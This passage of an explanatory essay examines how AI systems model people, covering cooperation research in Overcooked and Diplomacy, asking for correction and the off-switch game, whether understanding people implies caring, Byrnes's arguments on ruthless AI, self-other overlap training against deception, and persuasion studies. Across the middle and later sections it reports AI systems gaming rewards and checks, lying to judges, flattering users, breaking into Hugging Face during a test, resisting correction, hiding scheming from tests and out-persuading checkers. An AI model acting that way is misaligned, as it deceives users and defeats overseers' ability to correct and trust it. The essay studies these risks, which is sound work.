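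They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points whenever they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, and used behaviour cloning to build a model of a human player from them. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cook with this model. Output mimicry was confined to the agent's practice partner, which was used only during training.

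This agent did much better than agents trained by self-play when the researchers paired it with a second human model, built from separate recordings. With real people it was still better in most kitchens, but the advantage was smaller and only sometimes statistically significant. The human model was useful even though it predicted real players rather badly. A rough model was less useful to a planning program that treated it as exactly right. That program sometimes got stuck, and scored far below a version with the correct model.

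*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) then got better results without recording anyone. The researchers trained a collection of agents by self-play and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. A new agent learned to cook with all of them. Because its partners had different habits and made different mistakes, it couldn't rely on any one way of playing. It scored higher with new human partners than agents trained by self-play or with a cloned human model, and people strongly preferred it.

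How well variety among practice partners can replace knowledge of people depends on the kind of variety. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person may dislike onions and want to make only tomato soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignored this preference and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Its practice partners had varied in skill, but all had been trying to score points, and none had a separate preference for tomatoes. The paper's remedy is to include partners with such preferences. This still requires no recordings of people, but the designers have to guess what kinds of preferences people might have.

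*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on deliberately different ways of sharing the work. When 25 people played with four kinds of agent in one kitchen, only this agent beat the 3.25 average score of people paired with an expert human. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.045), but it suggests that an agent can be a good partner without playing as a person would.

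In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents with a single partner but in an enormous number of randomly generated kitchens. They report that these agents worked better with people than agents trained with strong earlier methods. An agent that can't memorise one kitchen may have to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way. In *CooT* (2025), the agent adapts during play by using its partner's recent actions to choose its own. Participants in the human study played with seven agents in each of three kitchens, so each person could compare the agents directly.

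### Diplomacy and human conventions

The result was different in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their moves at the same time. They can rarely advance without another player's help, so a player who can't tell what the others expect will usually do badly.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues used only self-play to train an agent for the version of Diplomacy without messages. Their method was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full seven-player game, however, the agent's way of playing was incompatible with that of agents whose training had begun with human games. In a game between two players with directly opposed interests, self-play can find a strategy that is safe against any opponent. With seven players, there can be several stable ways for everyone to play, and a good move in one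 may be a bad move in another.

The same researchers and others published *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* in 2022. Their new agent looks for strong moves but pays a penalty for departing from a model of human play. In its simplest form, the rule is

P(move) ∝ h(move) × exp(value of move / λ)

where h is the probability that the human model gives the move, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people would play a certain move only 1% of the time, but the agent calculates that it is worth 1 unit more than the usual one. If λ is 1, the agent plays it about 3% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it plays it more than 99% of the time. The agent can therefore improve on human play when the gain is large enough, but otherwise stays close to what the others expect. Two versions of it entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people,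 and came first and third in the ratings.

Later in 2022, Meta's researchers introduced Cicero, which also negotiated with other players in English. Self-play could not have taught it English, since nothing about the game determines which words people use.

Overcooked and Diplomacy both involve human conventions, but an agent in Overcooked can usually cope without knowing them in advance, because it loses little by watching its partner for a few seconds. In Diplomacy, an agent may lose territory before it discovers that its neighbour expected support. A robot that has to pass people in a corridor is in a similar position to the Overcooked agent. Suppose 95% of people keep to the right. Self-play could just as easily teach the robot to keep to the left, and it would then block nearly everyone. If it trained with partners who used either side, it could learn to slow down, see which way a person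 was moving and take the other side. Data about people would let it pass them without slowing down.

Human data matters most when there are many possible conventions, when a person's behaviour doesn't quickly reveal which one she is using, and when a wrong guess has serious consequences. An assistant talking to the daughter faces all three conditions. It cannot work out from first principles what "palliative" means to her family or whether a long pause is an invitation to continue. It also lacks the score that defined success for every agent in these experiments. A system trained without human data can learn to help people make soup only because someone has already specified that they want soup.

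### Asking and accepting correction

If a system doesn't know what someone wants, it can ask. Dietrich and colleagues think AI should be a good member of a team, which includes recognising problems it can't solve alone and knowing whom to ask for help. The assistant with the scan report might ask an oncologist about an ambiguous phrase in it, but only the daughter can tell it how much she wants to hear.

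The assistant may need a much less accurate model of her if it asks what she wants. Suppose giving her the prognosis has a value of 10 if she wants it now and −30 if she would rather hear it from a doctor. Saying nothing has a value of 0, and asking subtracts 1 because it causes a delay and may worry her. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants to know now. Telling her straight away has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Asking first and following her answer has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

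With these values, asking is the best choice whenever the probability is between 10% and about 97%. The assistant doesn't need to know whether it is 30% or 90%, which would be hard to estimate for a stranger. But it does need to know that unwanted bad news is much worse than a short delay, which is also knowledge about people.

The AI also needs to know how people answer such questions. She might say yes out of politeness, or because she doesn't know how bad the news is. If half of the people who would rather wait said yes, the value of asking would fall from 7 to 4. That is still better than guessing, so answers don't have to be very reliable to be useful.

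The wording of the question is a bigger difficulty, because "Do you want to know how long he has?" gives away most of the answer. Doctors who use SPIKES, a protocol for breaking bad news, first ask what the person already understands and then how much they want to know. An assistant could follow the protocol without a detailed model of the daughter, because the people who wrote it had already thought about how patients react.

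Offering options helps someone who can recognise what she wants but cannot describe it. The assistant might offer to explain the whole report, explain only the medical terms, or help her prepare questions for the doctor. But if she wants to know whether to call her brother home from abroad, she may pick the closest option, and the assistant could mistake it for what she wants. Writing a good list requires a fair idea of what people in her position usually need.

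Recent experiments suggest that language models can learn to ask more useful questions. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Shirley Wu and colleagues point out that developers usually train models to give the best immediate reply, which encourages them to guess what a user means. They instead rewarded replies that led to a better result later in the conversation. In a study of 201 people, which mostly tested help with writing, this raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. However, the researchers used another language model to play the user when estimating how a conversation would continue, so the system learned when to ask questions by practising on an imitation of people.

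A system can also propose an action and let someone stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose the assistant has drafted a message telling the brother about the scan. It estimates a 60% chance that sending the message would be worth 4 to the daughter and a 40% chance that it would be worth −5. Sending it has an expected value of 0.4, and deleting it is worth 0. If the assistant shows her the draft and she always makes the right decision, the expected value is 0.6 × 4, or 2.4. An assistant that is uncertain about her wishes therefore has a reason to let her decide, even if its only goal is a good result.

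This reason weakens if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly 20% of the time, showing her the draft is worth 1.52, which is still much better than sending it. But if the assistant also becomes 95% confident that she would want the draft sent, sending it is worth 3.55 and showing it to her is worth 2.99, so the assistant sends it without asking.

That is reasonable if its confidence is justified. If it has misjudged the family, perhaps because the daughter and her brother haven't spoken for years, it will skip the check even though she would have stopped it. Ryan Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a system can fail to accept correction in this way when its designers have given it a wrong model. Designers could require the assistant to show her every message, whatever it calculates, so that her control doesn't depend on how well it understands her.

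She would still have to read the messages. Someone who has to approve forty drafts a day may soon approve them all without reading them, so an assistant that asks about everything can end up with no more guidance than one that never asks. To avoid that, the assistant has to predict which few decisions she would want to make herself.

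## Whether understanding what people feel leads to caring about it

An assistant that can predict which decisions the daughter wants to make herself could leave those decisions to her. Another could use the same prediction to hide them among forty routine drafts. Both would understand her equally well, but only the first would act as if her wishes mattered. The word "appreciate" does not distinguish between them, because appreciating someone's grief can mean either knowing about it or giving it weight in one's choices.

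### Knowing what someone feels and giving it weight

Suppose an app's owner gains 3 when the app keeps the daughter talking for another hour after midnight, and she loses 5 from the missed sleep. If the system gives her welfare a weight of w, it values the extra hour at 3 − 5w. With a weight of 1, the value is −2 and the system ends the conversation. With a weight of 0, the value is 3 and the system uses its model of her to keep her talking. For a malicious system with a weight of −1, the value is 8. All three systems could have the same accurate estimate of her loss, and improving that estimate would not change w.

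The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point with an example in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). An observer sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. She learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who stand there get some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give her a reason to join the queue only if she already likes ice cream, and no reason to care whether Ahmed gets his. Byrnes adds that hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets want and believe, and use that knowledge to kill them.

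Most people, though, feel a little sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, and may decide to avoid the queue if he looks foolish. Byrnes thinks this happens because people have innate drives to care about others and to fit in. Since nearly everyone has these drives, we easily assume they are part of understanding people.

Research on psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of guilt, supports the distinction between understanding people and caring about them. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys and other boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking, but they reported less concern for victims of aggression. The autistic boys had more trouble doing this but reported about as much concern as the comparison group.

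Physical reactions show a similar gap. James Blair and colleagues reported in 1997 that psychopathic prisoners sweated less than other prisoners when shown pictures of people in distress, but about as much as the others when shown threatening pictures.

The separation is incomplete, however. In 2012, Amy Dawel and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that people with psychopathic traits were also somewhat worse at recognising emotions in faces and voices. People may partly use their own reactions to read others, which could also explain the difficulty recognising disgust in Huntington's disease.

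Brain scans suggest that even simulating another person's feelings does not guarantee concern. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed psychopathic offenders films of hands touching affectionately or causing pain. The offenders showed less activity than other men in brain regions that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. But when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. If that activity reflects simulation, these men could simulate others' feelings when asked but were less inclined to do so otherwise. A machine that mimicked human processes might likewise simulate the daughter's pain only when this helped it achieve another goal.

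### Where an AI system gets its motives

An AI system that acted at random would almost never build a successful company, so one that succeeds must have some way of choosing actions that work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice for very impressive feats like this. Either the system imitates skilled people, or it chooses actions for their results. He calls the second *consequentialism*, and its main examples are reinforcement learning and planning algorithms.

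Pretraining is an unusually direct form of imitation because it turns observations of what people write straight into the model's own behaviour. Human brains can't do this, because hearing a word and moving the larynx to say it are different operations. Byrnes thinks people imitate others only because, consciously or not, they want to. For example, a teenager may take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does.

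He infers that a model that learns to write like humans also picks up human-like desires and habits. People who are kind in ordinary writing are seldom plotting something, so a model that continues such writing should seldom be plotting either. How pretraining works is well established. The inference about motives is less certain, but it fits the generally friendly behaviour of assistants trained mostly by imitation.

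A system driven by reinforcement learning gets its aims from its reward. Watching Ahmed would teach it how queues work and what Ahmed will probably do, and it would use those facts to pursue those aims, as it uses facts about gravity. If its reward rises when a person seems happy, drugging her may raise the reward more than helping her. A penalty for lying would in effect punish only the lies that are caught. Experiments support part of this claim, since simple agents often exploit flaws in their rewards. One program paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. But that program had no knowledge of people to misuse, so it is weaker evidence of how an advanced system would treat them.

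Current language models combine both kinds of training. Byrnes's *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) links each kind to a typical way of misbehaving.

| What training copies or rewards | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Bing's 2023 chatbot, which urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
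| Passing an automatic check, such as a software test | Doing whatever satisfies the check | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Approval from another AI model | Tricking the judge | Models that lie about their work on hard tasks |

The first row shows that imitation can bring in bad motives as well as good ones. The third row refers to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. This conclusion fits Byrnes's view of rewards for success, but it can't show which part of the agents' training was responsible.

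Byrnes says he relies on other people's reports about these models. One reader also pointed out that imitation does not explain why Bing's chatbot behaved so much worse than other models of the same period.

### How quickly rewards for success could displace kindness

Byrnes expects imitation to help less as rewards for success shape more of a model's behaviour. For example, suppose that after pretraining, a model has nine reliable kind habits for every treacherous one that would last only until betrayal became advantageous. Human raters can't tell the two sorts apart, so training on their ratings strengthens both equally and the ratio stays at 9 to 1. If developers instead reward success, and each round of training doubles the strength of the treacherous habits relative to the reliable ones, the ratio is 9 to 16 after four rounds.

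The forecast depends on treachery earning more reward than the reliable habits. If overseers caught and punished treachery so often that each round strengthened it only half as much as the reliable habits, the ratio after four rounds would be 144 to 1 in favor of the reliable habits.

Byrnes thinks imitation still accounts for most of what models can do. He illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* with invented figures for a difficult proof. An untrained model would find the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with 0.1%, one trained on ratings with 1%, and one also rewarded for correct answers with 30%. On these figures, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95%. In an interview with Liron Shapira (2026), he also cites a study in which models trained with such rewards seldom found answers that the earlier model could not have found in a thousand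 attempts, which suggests that the rewards seldom raised the probability of an answer by more than about a thousandfold, or ten doublings.

How much the rewards contribute, though, depends on whether we count the improvement on each step or on the whole problem. In the discussion below *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will solve it once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises that figure to 95%, the model will solve it in 36% of attempts. Byrnes regards the change as modest because the model could already take every step, but the model's chance of solving the whole problem has doubled about 65 times.

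A reader objected, more seriously, that none of this measures motives. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts that have almost nothing to do with its goals, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for. Goals might take very little information to describe, so a small amount of reinforcement learning could change them greatly. Byrnes largely agreed, but replied that pretraining also affects goals, because a model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat may act on similar plans once it can use tools. Still, he knows no way to calculate from first principles how fast rewards for success weaken a model's kindness, and relies on how models have behaved so far.

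Byrnes's forecast about superintelligence goes well beyond current models. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without outside help. Byrnes thinks today's models could not, because they would have to keep retraining themselves on their own new ideas, and something would have to select which ideas to keep. Errors would build up until the models became useless unless the ideas were tested by their results. But that test would eventually shape nearly everything the models did, leaving little of the kindness they had learned from human text.

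He doubts that language models will get that far. He expects a new kind of AI that learns and plans by methods like the brain's, but without the direct imitation that pretraining provides. Such a system would mimic important human processes but would still be ruthless unless its designers found a way to add concern for people. Nobody has built one, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning about how such systems would work.

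### What his critics answer

Levoso, a reader of the 2026 essay, argued that a good enough imitator would also imitate how people invent things, including the restraint they show in the process. On this view, a model that invented nothing in the sealed world would be imitating people poorly. Byrnes replied that models are much better at imitating people at a given moment than at imitating how people change. He said a model that read the diaries of a thousand students learning an area of mathematics would learn the mathematics and the students' usual mistakes, but he doubts it would learn how to develop a field that nobody has invented yet.

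Another reader thought it more likely than not that developers could keep advanced language models kind by continuing to train their character as they learned. People also interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Someone who cares about her patients, for example, learns from a bad outcome how to look after them better. On this view, learning from results need not weaken the values used to judge them. Byrnes thinks the objective that drives the learning will eventually override the model's character, but he has not shown that developers couldn't make character a lasting part of that objective.

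A third reader questioned whether treachery is worthwhile. The reader argued that someone who only pretended to love his partner would have to keep up two stories at once, which people are good at noticing, and that developers can also inspect an AI's internal workings and test it in situations it believes are real. Byrnes answered that keeping two stories apart is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss a television plot and then the actors. He expects a very capable system to recognise tests, and thinks that training it not to show signs of scheming might teach it to hide them.

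Neither side can settle this yet, but Byrnes has said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model only with rewards for success and got one that wasn't ruthless. He would probably also be confused if such training made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable as any language but the model stayed kind.

### Rewards modelled on human social instincts

People are the obvious counterexample to the claim that minds which pursue results must be ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and attributes people's lack of ruthlessness to rewards that evolution built into the brain. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns during life, including the cortex, and a part that supplies innate drives, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes wants to find out how the second part produces compassion, then write something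 similar into an AI's reward. *Social drives 1* (2025) presents this research as a way to explain human morality and a possible tool for AI safety.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers two such rewards. *Sympathy Reward* is positive when the system thinks that someone it regards as a friend feels good, and negative when it thinks she feels bad. *Approval Reward* works the same way but depends on how she feels about the system. Byrnes believes that in people, Approval Reward also leads to pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out two other human drives, which make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights with them.

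Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a powerful system that cared only about good feelings might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. For a smaller example, suppose the daughter's assistant expects the truth about the scan to make her feel −8 and a comforting lie to make her feel 3. With Sympathy Reward alone, it lies. If it also gets an Approval Reward of −20 when she finds out, and the chance of that is p, the lie is worth 3 − 20p. The assistant then tells the truth only if p is above 55%, so it has less reason to be honest as it gets better at deceiving her.

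Byrnes has argued both sides of this problem at length. He notes that people also care how they would look to someone who isn't there, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. If the assistant took pride in its honesty, that could reduce the lie's value to it by 20, to −17, whether or not she found out, and the assistant would tell her the truth. But this pride may need occasional real disapproval to sustain it, and people with unchecked power often behave badly.

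The system would also need to care about the right beings. If its sympathy were too narrow, it might care about people as little as most people care about bacteria, and if it were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Both rewards also depend on what the system believes about people's feelings, so errors in its human model would become errors in its motives, such as a reason to sedate people if it mistook sedation for calm.

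No experiment has tested whether these rewards would make an advanced AI care about people. Byrnes says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that his account of the brain still needs experimental data, especially about how the relevant neurons connect. Even a correct account might not transfer to AI, since human drives develop in a human body, among other people and over many years. Byrnes also does not want to copy human instincts exactly, because they include status-seeking and bloodlust.

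### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

A second approach changes a model's internal representations instead of designing a new reward. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They took the idea from research on empathy. In 2018, for instance, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues found that people who had given a kidney to a stranger showed unusually similar brain activity when they felt pain and when they watched a stranger in pain.

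The method uses pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether they concern the model or someone else. The researchers record the model's internal numbers for each sentence, then train it to make the numbers for each pair more alike. If the numbers were 2 and 5 for the "you" sentence and 4 and 1 for the "Bob" sentence, the squared differences would be 4 and 16, and training would adjust the model to lower their average of 10.

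In the main test, a burglar wanted to steal an expensive object, and the model had to recommend one of two rooms to him. The researchers counted it as deception if the model recommended the room with the cheap object.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

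The training had little effect on the models' general abilities. The method also reduced deception in a simple game where agents trained by reinforcement learning had learned to lead a rival away from a goal.

These effects are large, but they are weak evidence that the models care about people, since many caring people would lie to a burglar. The models may also have learned something simpler than honesty. If training makes a model treat "Where should Bob go?" like "Where would you go?", it may name the room with the expensive object because it would choose that room. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need tests in which honesty and the model's own preference lead to different answers.

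Overlap can also extend only the concern a system already has. If a model treats its own losses as unimportant, representing the daughter's losses the same way will not make them matter to it. Too much overlap would make the model less accurate. The assistant knows what the scan shows and the daughter does not, so it has to keep its beliefs separate from hers. The method would need to merge whatever makes an outcome matter while keeping knowledge and preferences separate, and nobody has shown that it can do this in an advanced system.

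### Mimicry as a source of motives

Systems can use methods such as inverse planning to predict some of what people want without thinking as they do, but no comparable method reliably makes a system care. A system could use a theory of grief to predict what would make a widow feel worse, but the theory would give it no reason to avoid doing it. If Byrnes is right about pretraining, developers have so far given machines anything like human concern mainly by having them imitate people, and largely as a by-product of making them capable. The case for mimicking humans may therefore be stronger for giving AI systems humanlike motives than for making their models of people accurate.

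This would not justify copying people indiscriminately. Mimicking human output can reproduce kind words without the motive behind them, as a psychopath sometimes does, and it can also reproduce human spite. The brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines would learn as humans do but lack the drives that make most people kind. If resemblance helps, an AI would have to resemble people in whatever makes them care about others' welfare, which could be a small part of the mind.

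Concern can also make up for some inaccuracy. An assistant that gives weight to the daughter's wishes but predicts them poorly has a reason to ask her what she wants. If it instead predicted her perfectly but gave her wishes no weight, it would have a reason to word the question so that she gave the answer it preferred.

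## Building AI systems that model people as little as possible

Nobody has a reliable way to make an AI system care about people, so some researchers would rather build systems that know very little about them. Kumar and Garrabrant made the best-known case for this in 2019. They wanted more practical research on advanced AI without human models, because nearly all the detailed safety proposals of the time relied on such models.

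### Checking a system that can predict its checkers

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an advanced AI that designs the transit system for a new city. The planners first test it on made-up cities, some of them very odd, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant think the planners should trust these designs more if the system does not model people. A system that models people may have learned what makes planners approve of a design as well as what makes a design good. The test can't distinguish good designs from ones that merely win approval, because it consists of asking whether planners approve.

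Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and planners approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 90% of the time. But if the system can predict the planners' reactions and presents its bad designs so well that they approve 90% of those too, an approved design is good only half the time, the same as if the planners hadn't checked. This could happen even if the system doesn't intend to deceive them, if it aims for approval and finds good-looking designs more easily than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

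Avoiding human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When planners reject a design, developers adjust the system and try again, so a bad system may eventually pass by luck. If seven versions produced bad designs, and each had a 10% chance of approval, the chance that at least one would pass is 52%. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this than about a system that models its checkers, because that system can search constantly for whatever pleases them, not only when developers revise it.

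Planners could also use checks that don't depend on their own judgment, such as running the design on records of real journeys. But a system can learn to exploit an automatic check without knowing anything about people, as the program that paused Tetris did. The danger is that a system models whatever is checking it, whether that is a person or an automatic test.

The argument is also stronger against some human models than others. An AI system that designs transit has to know where people live and when they travel, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede, but it doesn't have to know which graphs impress a planning committee. It could learn little about the committee from passenger counts, but much more from a detailed psychology of passengers, because much of that psychology would also apply to committee members.

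### Why knowledge of people can make errors worse

Even developers with a correct theory of safe AI might make a mistake in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the worst results of such mistakes are more likely if the system knows what people care about. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the goal, a system built to solve puzzles will try to fail at them, but a system built to make people happy will use its knowledge of what they care about to try to make them miserable.

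OpenAI made this mistake on a small scale in 2019, when Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A coding error reversed the reward while training ran overnight, so the model was rewarded for text that raters would score low. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by morning the model was writing nothing else. The model could find this unwanted text because the researchers had trained it to recognise people's preferences.

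Accurate knowledge of people's values creates another danger if outsiders can reach the system. Someone could try to control an assistant that cares about the daughter with the scan report by threatening to hurt her, while the same threat would have no effect on a theorem prover. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention that a system trained to predict people might develop a part that makes its own plans, because people make plans, but they think human models increase this risk only slightly.

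Knowledge of people also prevents many errors. An AI system that designed transit stations without knowing anything about people might put an entrance at the top of a long staircase, where passengers in wheelchairs couldn't reach it. Kumar and Garrabrant could accept this, because their claim is about the worst outcomes. Models of people might make accidents rarer but the worst accidents more severe, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

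### Simulated people who might suffer

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system might harm the people inside its own models. If a model of a person is detailed enough, it may share whatever makes people matter morally, including the ability to feel pain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such beings "mind crime".

Suppose the assistant compares 20 ways of telling the daughter her father's prognosis by simulating her in detail through each conversation. If the simulation really grieves, the assistant has caused grief 20 times to make one real conversation gentler. It might do this for millions of users and delete every simulation afterwards.

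Whether a detailed simulation could grieve depends partly on whether functionalists or critics such as Block are right about feelings. The dispute matters much less for cruder models, because hardly anyone thinks that a table of average responses to bad news suffers, however accurate it is.

This argument is therefore mostly about process mimicry. If a designer can predict the daughter's reactions well enough from a theory of grief, the possibility that a simulation would suffer is a reason to use the theory instead. But if simulation theorists are right that only a process like hers can predict some reactions, the most accurate model might also be the one most likely to suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate how likely that is. Nobody knows how detailed a simulation would have to be to suffer, so designers cannot yet tell which models to avoid.

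### Whether manipulation requires a detailed human model

Kumar and Garrabrant say a good psychological model of people makes it much easier for an AI system to deceive them, hide from them and exploit their mistakes. They describe human modelling as so close to manipulation that a small change in design could turn one into the other. Recent persuasion experiments give some idea of how much a system needs to know about people to influence them, though persuasion is not always manipulation.

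In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. The persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers, several AI models, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. AI changed people's ratings more than any group of humans did. The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that showed what AI would have written in their place, and separately limited AI to human message length and writing speed.

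| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The limits removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters and reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

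So AI's advantage seems to have come largely from saying more, which requires knowing the subject but not much about the listener. That weakens the case that avoiding models of people protects against manipulation. An AI transit designer that knew nothing about planners' psychology might still overwhelm them with claims they had no time to check. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

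The effects were large in the short term. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the policy experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These results don't show which internal model made the AI systems persuasive. All the systems had learned from human text, and the researchers told them to persuade by providing information because earlier studies had found that this works. So some knowledge of people came from their training and some from the instructions.

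In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment to try to separate persuasion from one use of a human model. They used a game with three policy proposals. In a typical game, the target first prefers proposal C. Learning two particular facts would make it switch to A, which the persuader wants, but learning all the facts would make it choose B. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, then reveal only the right facts.

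When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded in 6% of games and people succeeded in 29%. When the researchers showed the persuader what the target knew and valued, o3 succeeded in 65% and people in 22%. The model could use this information but did not get it by asking. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Yet when people played the target and the persuader again had to ask, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%, though this difference could be due to chance.

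Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around what they think. They caution that o3's failure with the program might instead reflect poor memory, difficulty planning several steps ahead, or trouble with an uncooperative partner. Neither experiment tested a system that had learned nothing about people. Such a system would hardly be able to persuade anyone if it couldn't use language. The evidence suggests that removing detailed models of individuals would not be enough to prevent manipulation, and that removing nearly all knowledge of people might prevent it but would make the system much less useful.

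### Designs that need little knowledge of people

The most successful systems of this kind do narrow scientific work. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from protein sequences and measured structures. Biologists find it extremely useful, although it doesn't model them. They still have to decide which proteins are worth studying. A system that developed a whole treatment would also need to predict which side effects patients will tolerate and whether they will remember to take a pill four times a day.

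Formally specified tasks allow a wider range of work. A theorem prover searches for a proof of a statement written in a precise logical language, and a small separate program checks every step. This is the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want, because a proof that merely looks convincing will not pass. But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to judge whether the statement expresses what people want.

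That is much harder outside mathematics. Suppose planners ask for the lowest average journey time for 10,000 daily passengers. Closing a quiet line would add 40 minutes to the journeys of 100 people, and spending the savings elsewhere on the network would cut one minute from everyone else's. Total travel time would fall by 9,900 − 4,000 = 5,900 minutes, so the system closes the line. If those 100 people were travelling to a dialysis clinic, most planners would object, but their specification didn't take into account why people were travelling. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit goals usually leave out things people care about, and they see no way to automate turning vague wishes into good specifications without modelling people.

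Limits on side effects try to make such omissions less harmful. The designer subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

score = value of the task − λ × size of the change

where λ sets how heavily changes count. Such a penalty could stop a system from demolishing a neighbourhood to save passengers a few seconds. However, people want some large changes. Suppose one plan builds the metro that the city asked for, another builds it in a way that floods the old town, and both have a task value of 10 and a change of 100 units. If λ is 0.05, both plans score 5. If λ is 0.2, both score −10, and the system does nothing. No value of λ separates the plans, because the formula doesn't contain the information that people want a metro and do not want a flood. A finer measure of change could include it, but that measure would then be a partial model of what people value.

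Other safeguards restrict a system without telling it what would be useful. Designers can train it so that it has no reason to resist interruption, run it on isolated computers, or limit it to answering questions. People still read the answers, so a system that models people could influence the world through its readers.

The most direct approach is to change the training data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in virtual worlds generated by a program would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. It might learn to navigate, build tools and run experiments. But it couldn't follow instructions in English, and learning English would also teach it about the people who speak the language.

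Developers could instead train on ordinary text with certain topics removed. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this for dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The models kept their other abilities and resisted considerable further training on the missing material, but they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. Information about people would be much harder to remove, because nearly every document contains evidence about its author. Even a chemistry textbook that never mentions people shows what its author expected students to find confusing.

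### What Shah thinks avoidance would cost

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees that few people work on avoiding human models, but he thinks there is a good reason for this. The most useful systems will be those with the most information about what people want, and a system with that much information understands people very well.

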